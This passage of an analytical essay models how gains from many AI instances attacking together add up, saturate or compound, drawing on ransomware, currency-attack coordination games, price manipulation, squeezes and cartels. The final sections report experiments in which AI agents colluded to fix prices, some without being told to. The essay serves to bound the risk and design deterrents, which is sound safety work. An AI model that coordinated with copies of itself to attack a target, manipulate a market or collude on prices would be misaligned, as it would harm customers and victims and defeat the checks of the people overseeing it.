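The sources disagree about Cleo, probably because Coveware's statistics cover only the cases it handled. The drop in the payment rate from GoAnywhere to MOVEit, only a few months later, is weaker evidence than it looks that having more victims makes each one less likely to pay. Coveware's figure of 2,000 to 3,000 victims includes organizations affected indirectly. A rate of 2.5% implies that 50 to 75 of them paid. If most of those were among the 250 to 440 organizations hit directly, the rate in that group could have been 11% to 30%, which is not clearly lower than in the earlier campaigns.

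Coveware attributes the longer decline mainly to victims learning that paying doesn't release them from the duty to report a breach, barely reduces the risk of lawsuits and doesn't ensure that the thieves delete the data. Such learning would reduce what later campaigns earn even if the gains within each campaign added up. The evidence is therefore consistent with additive gains from MOVEit but doesn't rule out saturation.

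The gang's gain was probably much smaller than its victims' losses. Emsisoft multiplied the number of people affected by $165, IBM's average cost per record in a data breach, and got $15.8 billion. It offered this only as an illustration, and the method may give far too high a figure. Maximus, one of the largest victims, said in its *Form 8-K* (2023) that it expected to spend about $15 million on investigation and remediation after the theft of data on 8 to 11 million people, or less than $2 per person. If the other victims had similar costs per person, the total would be $130 million to $180 million. This is more than Coveware's estimate of the gang's takings, and it excludes lawsuits and any losses to the people whose data the gang stole.

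### Reversals, freezes and refusals

In the five thefts listed by Florêncio and Herley, banks blocked or recovered about four-fifths of the money. If banks did the same for 5,000 thefts of $2,000 each, the total gain would fall from $10 million to $2 million. The gains would still add up, because each theft would yield $400 on average regardless of how many others there were.

A freeze may only delay the gain. If a bank holds a payment for a week and then releases it, the thief still gets the full amount. But the delay also gives the customer time to complain and the bank time to cancel the payment, and if the bank cancels it, the thief gets nothing. When one theft leads the bank to freeze other accounts, the freeze prevents later thefts, so the gains from a sequence of thefts saturate.

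Shared fraud detection has the same effect across several companies. If banks warn one another about a new kind of theft, a group blocked at one bank can't start again at another. Such warnings reduce the total taken by thieves who target one bank after another, but they come too late for thefts that have already gone through at every bank.

A victim who refuses to pay lowers the total, though perhaps not by the full ransom, because the gang still has the data. Coveware reports that extortionists resell stolen data and return to earlier victims with new demands. Having many victims can also delay payments. During the MOVEit campaign, an expert quoted by TechTarget expected the gang to need several more weeks to publish all its victims' names, because it had to go through enormous amounts of data and negotiate. AI instances that each handled one victim could do this work in parallel.

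Compensation does not change how much the thieves gain or when they gain it. TechCentral's *Standard Bank victim of ‘well-planned’ crime* (2016) reported that, after the withdrawals in Japan, the South African bank said it had lost 300 million rand and its customers had lost nothing.

### When the sum is a safe upper bound

If the instances' gains are additive or saturating, the sum of what each could take alone is a safe upper bound on what they could take together. It remains safe when the group shares a cost. According to Coveware, the flaw that Clop used in the Accellion campaign reportedly traded for a few hundred thousand dollars. If a group pays $300,000 for a flaw that lets each member steal $2,000, it needs 150 members to break even. With 5,000 members, the average gain after this cost is $1,940, still below $2,000. A lone instance would lose money by buying the flaw and might look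 harmless, so a designer should add up what the instances could steal before costs.

The sum of what each instance would gain alone isn't a safe upper bound if many thefts can overwhelm a defense that works against a few. Suppose a bank's fraud team catches every theft but can reverse only 200 payments a day before they become final. An instance that acts alone and steals $2,000 keeps nothing, so the sum of the single gains is zero. If 5,000 instances each steal $2,000 on the same day, 4,800 of the payments become final, and the group keeps $9.6 million. The sum of the access limits would still be a safe bound here, since it is $10 million if each instance can send at most $2,000.

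Access limits cover only what they measure, however. A limit on payments doesn't restrict the value of the documents an assistant can read. Access limits also fail if the instances or their accomplices can change them. ICE's *8 members of New York cell of cybercrime organization indicted* (2013), a US government press release, describes how hackers broke into companies that process payments for prepaid debit cards. Such cards normally hold a fixed sum, but the hackers raised the balances and removed the withdrawal limits. In one attack, accomplices in 24 countries then made about 36,000 withdrawals in ten hours and took about $40 million. The original balances would not have shown how much the group could take.

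## When does an attack pay only if enough instances join?

Some attacks, like the one on the imaginary vault with 50 keys, bring in nothing until enough attackers take part. Economists have long studied a real example, in which traders attack a currency that a government has promised to keep at a fixed price.

### One attack against three levels of reserves

A government that *pegs* its currency promises to buy it from anyone at a set price. It pays with reserves of foreign money, and when these run out it has to let the price fall. Traders can bet on this by selling the currency to the government while the peg holds. If the peg breaks, the foreign money they received will buy back more of the currency than they sold.

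In *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, Obstfeld (1995) studied crises that can happen because traders expect them. In his game, two traders each hold 6 units of local currency, and the government's reserves are worth 20, 10 or 6 units at the pegged price. Suppose selling costs a trader 1 unit and foreign money gains 50% in value if the peg breaks. The table gives the traders' combined profit after costs.

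| Reserves | One trader sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1 | −2 |
| 10 | −1 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |

With reserves of 20, the government can buy all 12 units and have 8 left, so the peg holds and the sellers lose their costs. With reserves of 10, it can withstand one trader but not two. If both sell, each gets 5 units of foreign money, gains 2.5 and keeps 1.5 after costs. With reserves of 6, one trader can exhaust the reserves alone and keep a profit of 2. If a second trader also sells, the two split the same reserves and pay another unit in costs, which lowers their combined profit to 1.

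The traders and their method are the same in all three versions. Before costs, the total gain is zero with large reserves, compounds with medium ones (nothing for one trader, 5 for two) and saturates with small ones (3 for either one trader or two). So a designer can't tell how the gains combine from the kind of attack alone, because that depends on the attackers' resources relative to the target's defenses. If each trader held 12 units instead of 6, two together could exhaust reserves of 20, and one alone could exhaust reserves of 10. Four traders with 6 units each could also exhaust reserves of 20.

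### Prizes with a threshold

In general, let *k* be the smallest number of instances that can succeed and *W* the prize they take between them. Then

*V(n)* = 0 if *n* < *k*, and *V(n)* = *W* if *n* ≥ *k*.

As with the vault, the average gain peaks at *W*/*k* at the threshold, then falls as *W*/*n* as more instances join. The marginal gain is *W* for the instance that completes the group and zero for every other instance. The same formula could describe a committee vote that needs a majority, or a power grid that can lose a few plants but not many.

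Testing instances one at a time therefore doesn't show what they could gain by attacking together, and the vault would look impossible to open even in a test with 49 instances. A designer learns more by finding out how many keys the lock needs, or how large the reserves are, and comparing that with the number of instances that could take part.

The effect of a stronger defense also depends on whether it enlarges the prize. If the vault needed 100 keys instead of 50 but held the same amount, the highest average gain would fall from $4,000 to $2,000. Doubling a government's reserves doubles the number of traders needed to exhaust them, but it also doubles what the traders can take. Ten traders with 6 units each can exhaust reserves of 60 and gain 30 before costs, or 3 each, which is what one trader gains from reserves of 6. Larger reserves protect a currency only if they exceed the combined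 funds of all potential attackers.

Extra members help if some may fail. Suppose each instance turns its key only 90% of the time, independently of the others. A group of exactly 50 then opens the vault about once in 200 attempts. A group of 55 succeeds 52% of the time. A group of 60 succeeds 97% of the time, which gives an expected gain of about $3,200 per member. The most dangerous group is therefore larger than the threshold, and the highest average gain is lower than *W*/*k*.

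### Why people stop short of the threshold

In the game with reserves of 10, each trader should do whatever it expects the other to do. Like the vault example, the game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both traders hold back and one where both sell. If neither can see what the other will do, selling pays only if the other is at least 40% likely to sell.

In a larger group, each instance needs to be far more confident that each of the others will join. Suppose exactly 50 instances have keys to the vault, and each loses $1,000 by turning its key, whether or not the vault opens. If each instance's share would be $4,000, turning the key is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 25%. But all of the other 49 must also turn theirs, and if they decide independently, each has to be more than 97% likely to do so. If each is 95% likely, the chance of success is only 8%.

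This may explain why targets can stay vulnerable for a long time without an attack. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) notes that the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which tied several currencies together before the euro, was by most accounts ripe for attack for at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s, in that concerted selling at any time in that period would have forced governments to give up defending their exchange rates. On September 16, 1992, the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%, but the selling continued and the pound left the mechanism that evening. *Currency Crisis Models* (Danielsson, 2013) puts the eventual loss to the UK at £3.3 billion.

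Danielsson also points out that most attacks come after a country's economy has already weakened. Some of the delay may therefore have occurred because the targets were stronger earlier, not because traders failed to act together.

Fear of what others will do can also push people into joining. Suppose that 100 depositors have $1,000 each in a bank that holds $30,000 in cash and loans that would fetch $35,000 in a hurried sale. The bank can pay 65 withdrawals in full. In the model of such a bank in *Crises and Multiple Equilibria* (Angeletos, 2013), each depositor gets $650 if all 100 rush to withdraw, and anyone who waits while the others withdraw gets nothing. A depositor who expects a run should therefore join it, even though everyone would be better off if nobody ran. An instance could face the same choice if staying out of an attack on its platform meant losing its honest income when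 the platform collapsed.

### What a little uncertainty does

When an attack and the absence of one are both stable outcomes, theory doesn't predict which will happen. Morris and Shin showed that a small amount of uncertainty about the target can remove the ambiguity. In their model of a currency peg, a very weak currency loses its peg even if nobody attacks it, and a very strong one isn't worth attacking. In between, the government abandons the peg only if enough speculators sell. When everyone knows the currency's exact strength, both outcomes are possible throughout this middle range. When each speculator has a slightly different estimate of its strength, there is a single cutoff below which the peg always collapses and above which it always holds.

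The same reasoning applies to instances. Suppose that 100 instances could join an attack. Each one that joins pays $1,000 whatever happens and receives $4,000 if enough others join. None knows exactly how many are enough, but each has its own close estimate. An instance joins if it thinks the attack will succeed without any help. An instance with a slightly higher estimate expects some of the others to have lower ones and to join, so it joins too, and the same argument then applies to instances with still higher estimates. Similarly, an instance stays out if it thinks that even 100 would fail. One with a slightly lower estimate expects others to stay out, so it does the same, and the argument then applies to still lower estimates. The two arguments meet at a single estimate, and instances join if theirs is below it and stay out if theirs is above it.

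To find that number, consider an instance whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff. It can't tell whether its estimate is higher or lower than most of the others', so it should regard any number of participants from none to 100 as about equally likely. If the attack needs a fraction *a* of the instances, the chance that enough join is 1 − *a*. With a payment of *G* for success and a cost of *c*, the instance is indifferent when

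(1 − *a*) × *G* = *c*.

Here *G* is $4,000 and *c* is $1,000, so *a* is 75%. An attack goes ahead if it needs fewer than 75 of the 100 instances but not if it needs more, even though all 100 would profit from it if they could rely on one another.

Morris and Shin give a simpler formula for when everyone's information is almost exact. They assume that a speculator at the cutoff sees even odds of success, so an attack happens when the currency would fall by more than twice the cost of selling it. The odds are even only if the attack needs exactly half of the speculators, so the formula is correct only in that case.

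The difference matters when the number of potential attackers grows. Morris and Shin conclude that extra speculative money has little effect on when attacks happen if everyone is well informed. But it does have an effect if the odds depend on the share needed. A target that takes 80 instances to overcome is safe from 100 uncoordinated instances, because the share needed is 80%, which is above the cutoff, but it isn't safe from 200, because the share needed falls to 40%.

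Higher costs deter attacks, as Morris and Shin also find. If joining costs $2,000 instead of $1,000, the cutoff falls from 75% to 50%. A stake that defectors would certainly forfeit has the same effect, so a fairly small stake can protect a target with a high threshold from instances that can't coordinate. A coordinated group would still attack until the cost reached the full $4,000.

### Public information

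The result depends on what the speculators know about one another's knowledge. Suppose that a currency falls without an attack if its strength is below 20 on some scale, and that everyone's estimate is within 1 of the truth. A speculator whose estimate is above 21 knows that the currency won't fall by itself. Knowing that everybody else knows this too requires an estimate above 23, because the others' estimates may be up to 2 lower. Knowing that everybody knows that everybody knows requires an estimate above 25, and each further level adds 2. However strong the currency looks, there is therefore some level of knowledge about others' knowledge at which the speculators can't rule out doubt.

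A conspicuous public announcement can remove these doubts because everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it too. Morris and Shin compare it to a town hall meeting, where the whole audience is in one room. In their view, the $40 billion rescue the Clinton administration announced for the Mexican peso worked more because it was so public than because of its size.

Public information can also help attackers. If every instance receives a document proving that a target is weak, and knows that the others have it too, the instances no longer have to guess what the others believe. There can then be two stable outcomes again, and an attack that needs 90 of the 100 instances could succeed.

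### One large trader among many small ones

In 1997 the prime minister of Malaysia publicly blamed the financier George Soros for the attacks on Asian currencies. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta, Morris and Shin, 2004) examined whether one large trader makes such attacks more likely. In its model, a large trader controls a fraction λ of the money available for an attack, and many small traders control the rest. A successful attack pays 1 per unit sold, selling costs *t*, and the currency peg falls if at least a required share of the money joins. Each trader has a separate estimate of that share.

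If all the traders are small, the attack succeeds when the required share is below 1 − *t*, which agrees with the calculation for the 100 instances. If the large trader has all the money, it doesn't depend on other traders, so it attacks whenever it is confident enough of success. With very precise information, it attacks almost any peg that its money can break.

Between these extremes, the effect depends on what the large trader knows. If everyone is well informed but the large trader is far better informed than the others, the attack succeeds up to a required share of

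1 − *t* + λ*t*.

A large trader that is far worse informed than the others makes no difference until its share of the money exceeds *t*. The table shows the highest required share at which an attack succeeds when the cost is a quarter of the gain, as it was for the 100 instances.

| Large trader's share of the money | Far better informed than the others | Far worse informed than the others |
|---|---|---|
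| None | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 80% | 75% |
| 40% | 85% | 80% |
| 80% | 95% | 93% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

A well-informed trader with 40% of the money can't break a peg alone if doing so takes 85%. But it makes the attack possible by making small traders more willing to sell. They expect the large trader to sell when the peg is weak enough, so they have less reason to fear selling alone.

The large trader has much more influence if it moves first and the others can see what it does. In an earlier version of the paper, Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2001) show that small traders then all copy a far better informed leader's decision on whether to attack, whatever the leader's size. A poorly informed leader's move matters only because of the leader's size. If such a leader has 40% of the money and costs are the same as before, the others' attack succeeds up to a required share of 85% if the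 leader has already sold, but only up to 45% if it has not.

Evidence from real crises is less clear. Corsetti and colleagues report that an international study group couldn't agree on whether large traders had played a pivotal role in the 1997 Asian crisis. An earlier International Monetary Fund study had concluded that hedge funds moved later than most other investors.

### Are copies of one model many traders or one?

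Copies of one model can reasonably be compared to a single large trader. People hold back because they can't predict one another. Copies that recognize they will all reach the same decision, as in the share-trading example, are in effect choosing between an attack by everyone and an attack by no one, so they would not fear acting alone and would attack whenever the group would profit. Corsetti and colleagues suggest that the large trader could be a coalition of small traders who pool their money and information. If 100 instances with independent errors pooled their estimates of a target's strength, the average would typically be ten times as accurate as a single estimate. Copies that tend to make the same errors would gain less from pooling.

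But the copies may resemble many small traders. Each works on its own task from its own instructions and documents, and may not know how many others exist or what they have seen. One copy may have read that the vault needs 50 keys, and another that it needs 70. Even if they reason identically, they can reach different conclusions from different evidence, so each has to allow for the others deciding differently. They may also serve owners with conflicting interests. Under these conditions the copies face the same doubts as human speculators, and a target that can be breached only if most of them join may be safe.

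Copies of a model that think alike won't necessarily attack. If the model's training makes one copy refuse, it will probably make the others refuse too, and too few will join for the attack to pay. But a single change, such as a new instruction sent to every copy, could make them all defect at once, without the few early defections that would serve as a warning. Only experiments can show how closely copies' choices match in practice.

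The better comparison therefore depends on what the copies share. If they have the same goal and the same information, or can exchange messages freely, a designer should treat them as one large trader and assume they will reach any threshold within their combined means. If they share only their training, the small-trader model is more realistic, but relying on it is risky because one leaked document or open channel could make it wrong.

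The copies will often be only some of the potential attackers. Suppose 40 coordinated copies of one model work alongside 60 unrelated agents, and an attack needs 82 of the 100. The 40 copies can't do it alone, and the cutoff for 100 unrelated agents is 75, so they wouldn't attempt it. But if the costs are as before and the copies are much better informed than the other agents, the cutoff rises to 85 and the attack goes ahead.

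## Can instances acting together profit by moving or fixing prices?

When instances buy on a stolen secret, their own buying raises the price and reduces their profit. Other schemes profit from moving the price. A group that is owed more when a price rises can push that price up, and a group of sellers can hold back supply so that customers have to pay more.

### Why buying and selling again usually loses money

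A group of instances can't profit just by buying until the price rises and then selling, if sales move the price as much as purchases do. In the earlier market, a share trades at $100 and the price rises by $1 for every million shares bought. A group that gradually buys a million shares pays $100.50 on average. It also receives $100.50 on average when it gradually sells them, so it loses whatever it spent on fees, and a thousand instances would pay more in fees. *A Stochastic Thermodynamics Approach to Price Impact and Round-Trip Arbitrage* (2025) shows that when lasting price changes are proportional to the amount traded, they cancel out once all the shares are sold, and only the trading costs remain.

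Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, worked out when this kind of trading can be profitable. They considered a trader who has no special information about a share's value but knows exactly how its price reacts to orders, and who makes a *round trip*, a series of purchases and sales that cancel out. An order's price impact has a permanent part, which carries over into later prices, and a temporary part, which affects only that order. If the market reacts the same way at all times, some round trip makes money unless the permanent part is proportional to the order's size and equally strong for purchases and sales. The temporary part can take many other forms.

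Suppose instead that each order permanently moves the price by one cent times the square root of its size. A trader who buys 400 shares one at a time raises the price by $4 and pays an average of about $2 above the starting price. Selling the shares in four blocks of 100 lowers the price by only 40 cents, so the trader sells them for an average of $3.75 above the starting price and makes about $700.

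This is compatible with the square-root law found on the Tokyo exchange, because that law describes how far a large order has moved the price by the time it is complete, and some of the movement fades afterwards. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) also builds a model where the lasting effect of a whole large order is less than proportional to its size, yet round trips aren't profitable. Even where the permanent impact of single orders isn't proportional to their size, trading costs can outweigh the profit. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) notes that the best strategy in such a market might be not to trade.

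Huberman and Stanzl show that round trips can also pay if a market becomes deeper quickly enough, because the trader can push the price up while the market is thin and sell when sales hardly move it. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) likewise finds that selling again costs less if depth rises while the price is still far from its starting level.

Suppose an instance buys 10,000 shares in each of two periods, with the usual price impact of $1 per million shares, and sells all 20,000 in a third period, when sales don't move the price. It pays $100.01 a share and then $100.02, sells at $100.02 and makes $100. A hundred instances doing this together would push the price to $102 and make $1 million, a hundred times the total they could make separately.

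Gains from such flaws compound, growing with the square of the number of shares traded. For the same reason, the flaws are unlikely to last. Huberman and Stanzl don't consider a market viable if traders would want to trade unlimited amounts in it. They found that several published estimates of price impact would allow profitable round trips if taken literally, and concluded that researchers should estimate it differently.

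### Adding a bet on the price

A round trip that loses money can still be worthwhile if the trader also holds something that gains from the price movement. *Meta-CTA Trading Strategies and Rational Market Failures* (2022) gives a simple condition. If the trader holds *N* units of the asset, the round trip involves *Nᵣ* units at a cost of Δ*C* each, and the price rises by Δ*S*, the scheme pays when

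*N* × Δ*S* ≥ *Nᵣ* × Δ*C*.

For a group of instances, suppose that each of *n* members already holds *h* units of a contract that pays $1 for every dollar by which the share price exceeds $100 at the close of trading. Just before the close, each member buys *q* shares. If each share bought raises the price by *b*, the group's purchases of *nq* shares raise it by *bnq*. The contracts then pay

*nh* × *bnq* = *bn*²*qh*.

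If the group buys gradually, it pays on average half of the final price rise, or *bnq*/2 per share. If the price returns to $100 the next morning before the group can sell, it loses

*nq* × *bnq*/2 = *bn*²*q*²/2.

Its net gain is the difference,

*V(n)* = *bn*²*q*(*h* − *q*/2).

The scheme is profitable if each instance's contracts cover more than half the number of shares it buys, and profit is highest when the two numbers are equal. With *b* at $1 per million shares and *q* and *h* both at 10,000, one instance gains $50. A hundred instances acting together gain $500,000, compared with $5,000 in total if they acted separately on different days.

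The gain grows with the square of *n* because every purchase raises the value of everyone's contracts. One instance raises the price of 10,000 contracts by one cent each, while a hundred instances raise the price of a million contracts by a dollar each.

These figures depend on how the price responds. If everyone has to pay the final price, as in a batch auction, the group gains most by buying half as many shares as it has contracts, and its gain is half as large. If the impact follows the square-root law, the gain grows with *n* to the power of 1.5, so a hundred instances gain a thousand times as much as one, which is still ten times the sum of their separate gains. The group can gain more than the formula gives if it sells its shares before the price falls back by itself, because it then recovers some or all of the $500,000 it would otherwise lose on them.

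Instances with separate owners would gain much less, because each would prefer the others to do the buying. If a hundred instances each choose their purchases to maximize their own profit, and all pay the same average price, they buy just under 20,000 shares in total instead of a million. They gain about $19,600, or $196 each. Each instance's gain is still almost four times what it could make alone, because it benefits from the others' purchases.

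This scheme is more profitable in a thin market, while trading on a secret is less profitable there. Doubling *b* doubles the profit from pushing the price and halves the profit from a secret. The most vulnerable contracts are therefore large ones tied to the price of something few people trade.

### Where the growth stops

The formula fails for large enough groups because the gain comes from the people on the other side of the contracts, whose money is limited. If they have only $1 million between them, the payout reaches that limit with a hundred instances. A larger group can hold more contracts, so it can collect the same $1 million with a smaller price move, which costs less to make. The table shows the most that a coordinated group can gain.

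| Instances | Rise in price | Total gain | Gain per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.01 | $50 | $50 |
| 10 | $0.10 | $5,000 | $500 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| 122 | $0.82 | $664,000 | $5,443 |
| 200 | $0.50 | $875,000 | $4,375 |
| 1,000 | $0.10 | $995,000 | $995 |

The most dangerous group has about 122 members. If defectors are certain to forfeit their stakes, each stake has to be $5,443 to deter this group, more than a hundred times the amount estimated from testing one instance.

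The number of contracts available may cap the gain at a lower level. If other traders will sell the group contracts on only 100,000 shares in total, its maximum gain is $5,000, which it reaches when ten instances together buy 100,000 shares. Adding more instances doesn't increase the gain. Halving the number of contracts available cuts the maximum gain to a quarter.

Exchanges often limit how many contracts one trader can hold. Halving each instance's limit from 10,000 contracts to 5,000 cuts the gain of a group of up to a hundred instances to a quarter of what it was. But a group twice as large could then gain as much as before, so a limit on each account is weak protection if one owner can open many accounts. A single limit for all the instances under common control would hold their total gain to $50.

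Other traders may also make the price harder to push up, because anyone who thinks the share is worth $100 has a reason to sell at $101. They need time to notice the rise, so a contract that pays according to the price at a single moment is easier to exploit than one that uses an average over several days.

### Mango Markets

In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg used a scheme of this kind against Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts. According to BTC-ECHO's *Mango Markets*, he raised the price of MNGO, the platform's own token, by more than 1,300% within minutes. He then used his holdings at the inflated price as collateral to withdraw $110 million in other cryptocurrencies. According to a US regulator quoted in Godfrey's *Mango Markets Hacker Avraham Eisenberg's Fraud Charges Dismissed*, by manipulating the token's price, Eisenberg also raised the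 price of swaps on Mango Markets, which are contracts whose value follows the token's price.

The swaps had the same role as the side contracts in the formula. After a rise of 1,300%, a holding worth $1 million at the start would count as $14 million. Selling the holdings would have pushed the price down again, which is the usual problem with a round trip, but borrowing against them let Eisenberg take out money while the price was still high. He had no reason to repay the loan once the collateral had lost most of its value.

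He could not withdraw more than other people had deposited, however high the price rose. Godfrey reports that he later returned over $67 million, which would leave him about $43 million.

One person with enough money did all this, so the scheme doesn't require many participants. Instances that each controlled only a little money might have to pool it to move the price far enough. Their gains would compound until they had emptied the platform, then saturate.

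A jury convicted Eisenberg in April 2024, but the judge overturned the verdict on May 23, 2025. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) reports that he did so because the government had not sufficiently linked the trading to New York, where it held the trial, and had not proved that Eisenberg made a false statement, which a wire fraud conviction requires. According to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025), the judge vacated two convictions, for fraud and manipulation, and acquitted Eisenberg of the third charge. Prosecutors were left free to consider a new trial on the two vacated convictions. They have appealed the acquittal, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Eisenberg still faced civil suits from two US regulators after the ruling.

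Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) describes how a second judge relied on the ruling in acquitting two brothers accused of taking about $25 million by exploiting software used with Ethereum. The ruling doesn't establish that pushing prices is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged the alleged manipulation on other platforms by its effect on the broader market, regardless of how Mango Markets worked. But punishment is uncertain, which makes the courts a less reliable deterrent. If traders have to post a stake, a platform can confiscate it when they break its trading rules, without having to prove that anyone lied.

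### Corners and squeezes

A group can also profit by buying up something that other people are obliged to deliver. This is called a *corner*, and the pressure it puts on those people is a *squeeze*.

Suppose traders have sold contracts that oblige them to deliver oil at a certain depot, which holds 80,000 barrels. Each instance can buy contracts for 1,000 barrels and also buy 500 of the barrels in the depot. If 53 instances do so, they can demand 53,000 barrels while others still hold 53,500, so the sellers can deliver. With 54 instances, the demand is 54,000 barrels and others hold only 53,000, so the sellers are 1,000 barrels short and have to settle with the group. With 100 instances, the sellers are 70,000 barrels short.

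If the sellers have to pay $10 for each missing barrel, the group gains nothing with 53 instances, $10,000 with 54 and $700,000 with a hundred. The group may lose part of this gain when it sells its accumulated oil, since the price will probably fall once the squeeze ends. The gain stops growing if the sellers run out of money or can bring in oil from elsewhere.

The carmaker Porsche caused a squeeze in October 2008 by announcing that it controlled about 74% of Volkswagen's ordinary shares through direct ownership and options. The German state of Lower Saxony held another 20%, which left about 6% for everyone else. Short sellers, who had borrowed shares and sold them in the hope of buying them back for less, had to return about 12%. Their rush to buy drove the price from about €210 to more than €1,000 within two trading days. The price fell after Porsche said it would make up to 5% of the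 shares available. Porsche said it had wanted to take over Volkswagen, and a German court later acquitted two former Porsche executives of market manipulation.

If Porsche had controlled 30% fewer of Volkswagen's shares, short sellers could have found plenty elsewhere. The outcome depended on whether the shares not controlled by Porsche or Lower Saxony were enough to meet demand.

### Price-fixing and the sellers who stay out

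Instances that sell things for their owners can raise prices without buying anything by forming a *cartel*, a group of sellers who agree to charge more or sell less than they would if they competed. The difficulty is that sellers outside the cartel also benefit from the higher prices, and may take its customers.

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983) showed how serious this can be in *Losses from Horizontal Merger*. They studied companies that merge, but the same calculation applies to a cartel whose members act as one. Each seller decides how much to produce, and the price falls as the total rises. Measure output so that the profit on each unit sold is one minus the total output. With *N* identical sellers, each produces 1/(*N* + 1) and earns 1/(*N* + 1)². If *m* of them form a cartel, the market has only *N* − *m* + 1 independent sellers, so the cartel as a whole earns

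1/(*N* − *m* + 2)².

The table compares this with what the same members would earn by competing, for a market with ten sellers.

| Cartel members | Their total profit if they compete | Their total profit as a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0165 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.0413 | 0.0204 |
| 8 | 0.0661 | 0.0625 |
| 9 | 0.0744 | 0.1111 |
| 10 | 0.0826 | 0.2500 |

A cartel of eight of the ten sellers earns less than its members would by competing. It cuts their combined output by almost two-thirds, which raises the profit on each unit from 0.09 to 0.25, but the two outsiders respond to the higher price by nearly tripling their output, and each earns as much as the whole cartel. With nine members, only one outsider is left, and the cartel earns more than its members would by competing.

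The required share rises with the number of sellers. By the same formula, a cartel needs 92 of 100 sellers, or 970 of 1,000, for its members to earn more than they would separately. Even a cartel that meets this threshold is hard to sustain. Each member of a cartel of nine earns about 0.012, but a member that leaves while the other eight carry on earns 0.0625, about five times as much. Members therefore have a reason to leave, unless a single owner controls all nine.

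These results assume that outsiders have the capacity and time to expand. If the eight secretly cut their output and the other two keep theirs unchanged, the cartel can earn 0.167, two and a half times what its members earn by competing. Even two sellers can gain a little this way in a single period. So the results rule out a lasting profit for a small group, but not a brief one from a surprise cut. Even a lasting small cartel can profit if the outsiders have no spare capacity. If sellers offer somewhat different products and compete on price, the outsiders may even raise their own prices.

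A cartel profits every month until someone stops it, so the stakes have to cover the whole period. Suppose 1 in the table stands for $10 million a month. Ten sellers who collude then gain an extra $1.67 million a month between them, or about $167,000 each. If investigators take three years to prove the collusion, each stake has to be about $6 million.

### Experiments with AI sellers

AI agents have fixed prices in experiments without being told to. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a game where three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and competed on price to sell them, each trying to maximize its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut one another until they make almost no profit.

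When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Even without any direct means of communication, they could see one another's prices on a public board and matched them to the penny.

Copies of a model don't always cooperate easily, and thinking alike can evidently lead them to break an agreement together as well as keep one. In another Anthropic experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The agents could talk to one another, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

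*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used a market where sellers choose quantities, as in the cartel calculation. Over many rounds, two agents each decided how much of two products to make. They could collude by dividing the market, with each concentrating on a different product. The experiment builds on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two agents that couldn't communicate divided the market this way. They did so in all ten runs of the version where each agent could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival.

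Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, three with two copies of the same model and three with two different models. They scored collusion from 0 to 4. They based the score on how much the agents specialized and how much one agent dominated each product, compared with what theory predicts for competitors with the same costs. They ran each of the three conditions 90 times.

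In the first condition, with no rules against collusion, the average score was 3.1 and half of the runs reached the highest level. In the second, the agents' instructions forbade them to collude or divide the market, but this did not reliably improve the results. In the third, a program monitored public market data and could issue warnings, then fines, and finally suspensions. It told the agents their current status every round but never overrode their decisions. The average score fell to 1.8, and only five of 90 runs (5.6%) reached the highest level.

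This suggests that penalties can deter AI sellers when instructions don't. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the deterrence with a condition that resembles the average-gain rule, where the gain is the extra profit from one round of colluding. But if collusion takes ten rounds to detect, the penalty has to cover ten rounds of extra profit.

Neither experiment shows how the gain depends on the number of sellers who collude. The scores in *Institutional AI* measure how the agents divided the market, which may not match how much they earned. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the agents often produced more than a single owner of both companies would have chosen, so they missed some of the possible profit.

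### Larger markets and newcomers

All of these markets were simulations with at most eight sellers, and no seller could stay out of the collusion and take the others' customers. Collusion can be harder in real markets. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists conditions that make it easier, including high barriers to newcomers and a small number of participants who deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do.

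They give the example of French mobile phone companies. Before 2012, the three established companies avoided offering cheap plans, which would have drawn customers away from their more expensive ones. When a fourth company, Free Mobile, entered the market, all three launched low-cost brands to protect their market share. One newcomer was enough to end the arrangement, as we would expect from the cartel calculation.

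Studies of simple learning programs disagree about whether collusion persists as the number of participants grows. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* cites a study in which collusion disappeared as the number of companies grew to ten. But in its own simulation, a hundred traders learned by trial and error how much of their wealth to invest, and many frequently settled on cautious strategies that kept prices away from the competitive level. They did this without any agreement and without punishing traders who deviated.

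The same paper describes an earlier model in which such behavior seemed to require all the programs to use the same learning method and start learning at the same time. Copies of one AI model could easily meet both conditions. If 95 of 100 competing shops leave their pricing to the same AI model, they are above the threshold of 92, even if their owners have never spoken to one another. A newcomer outside the cartel that uses the same model might also match the cartel's prices instead of undercutting them. To judge the risk, a designer would need to know what share of a market's sellers use the same model, as well as how many instances are running.

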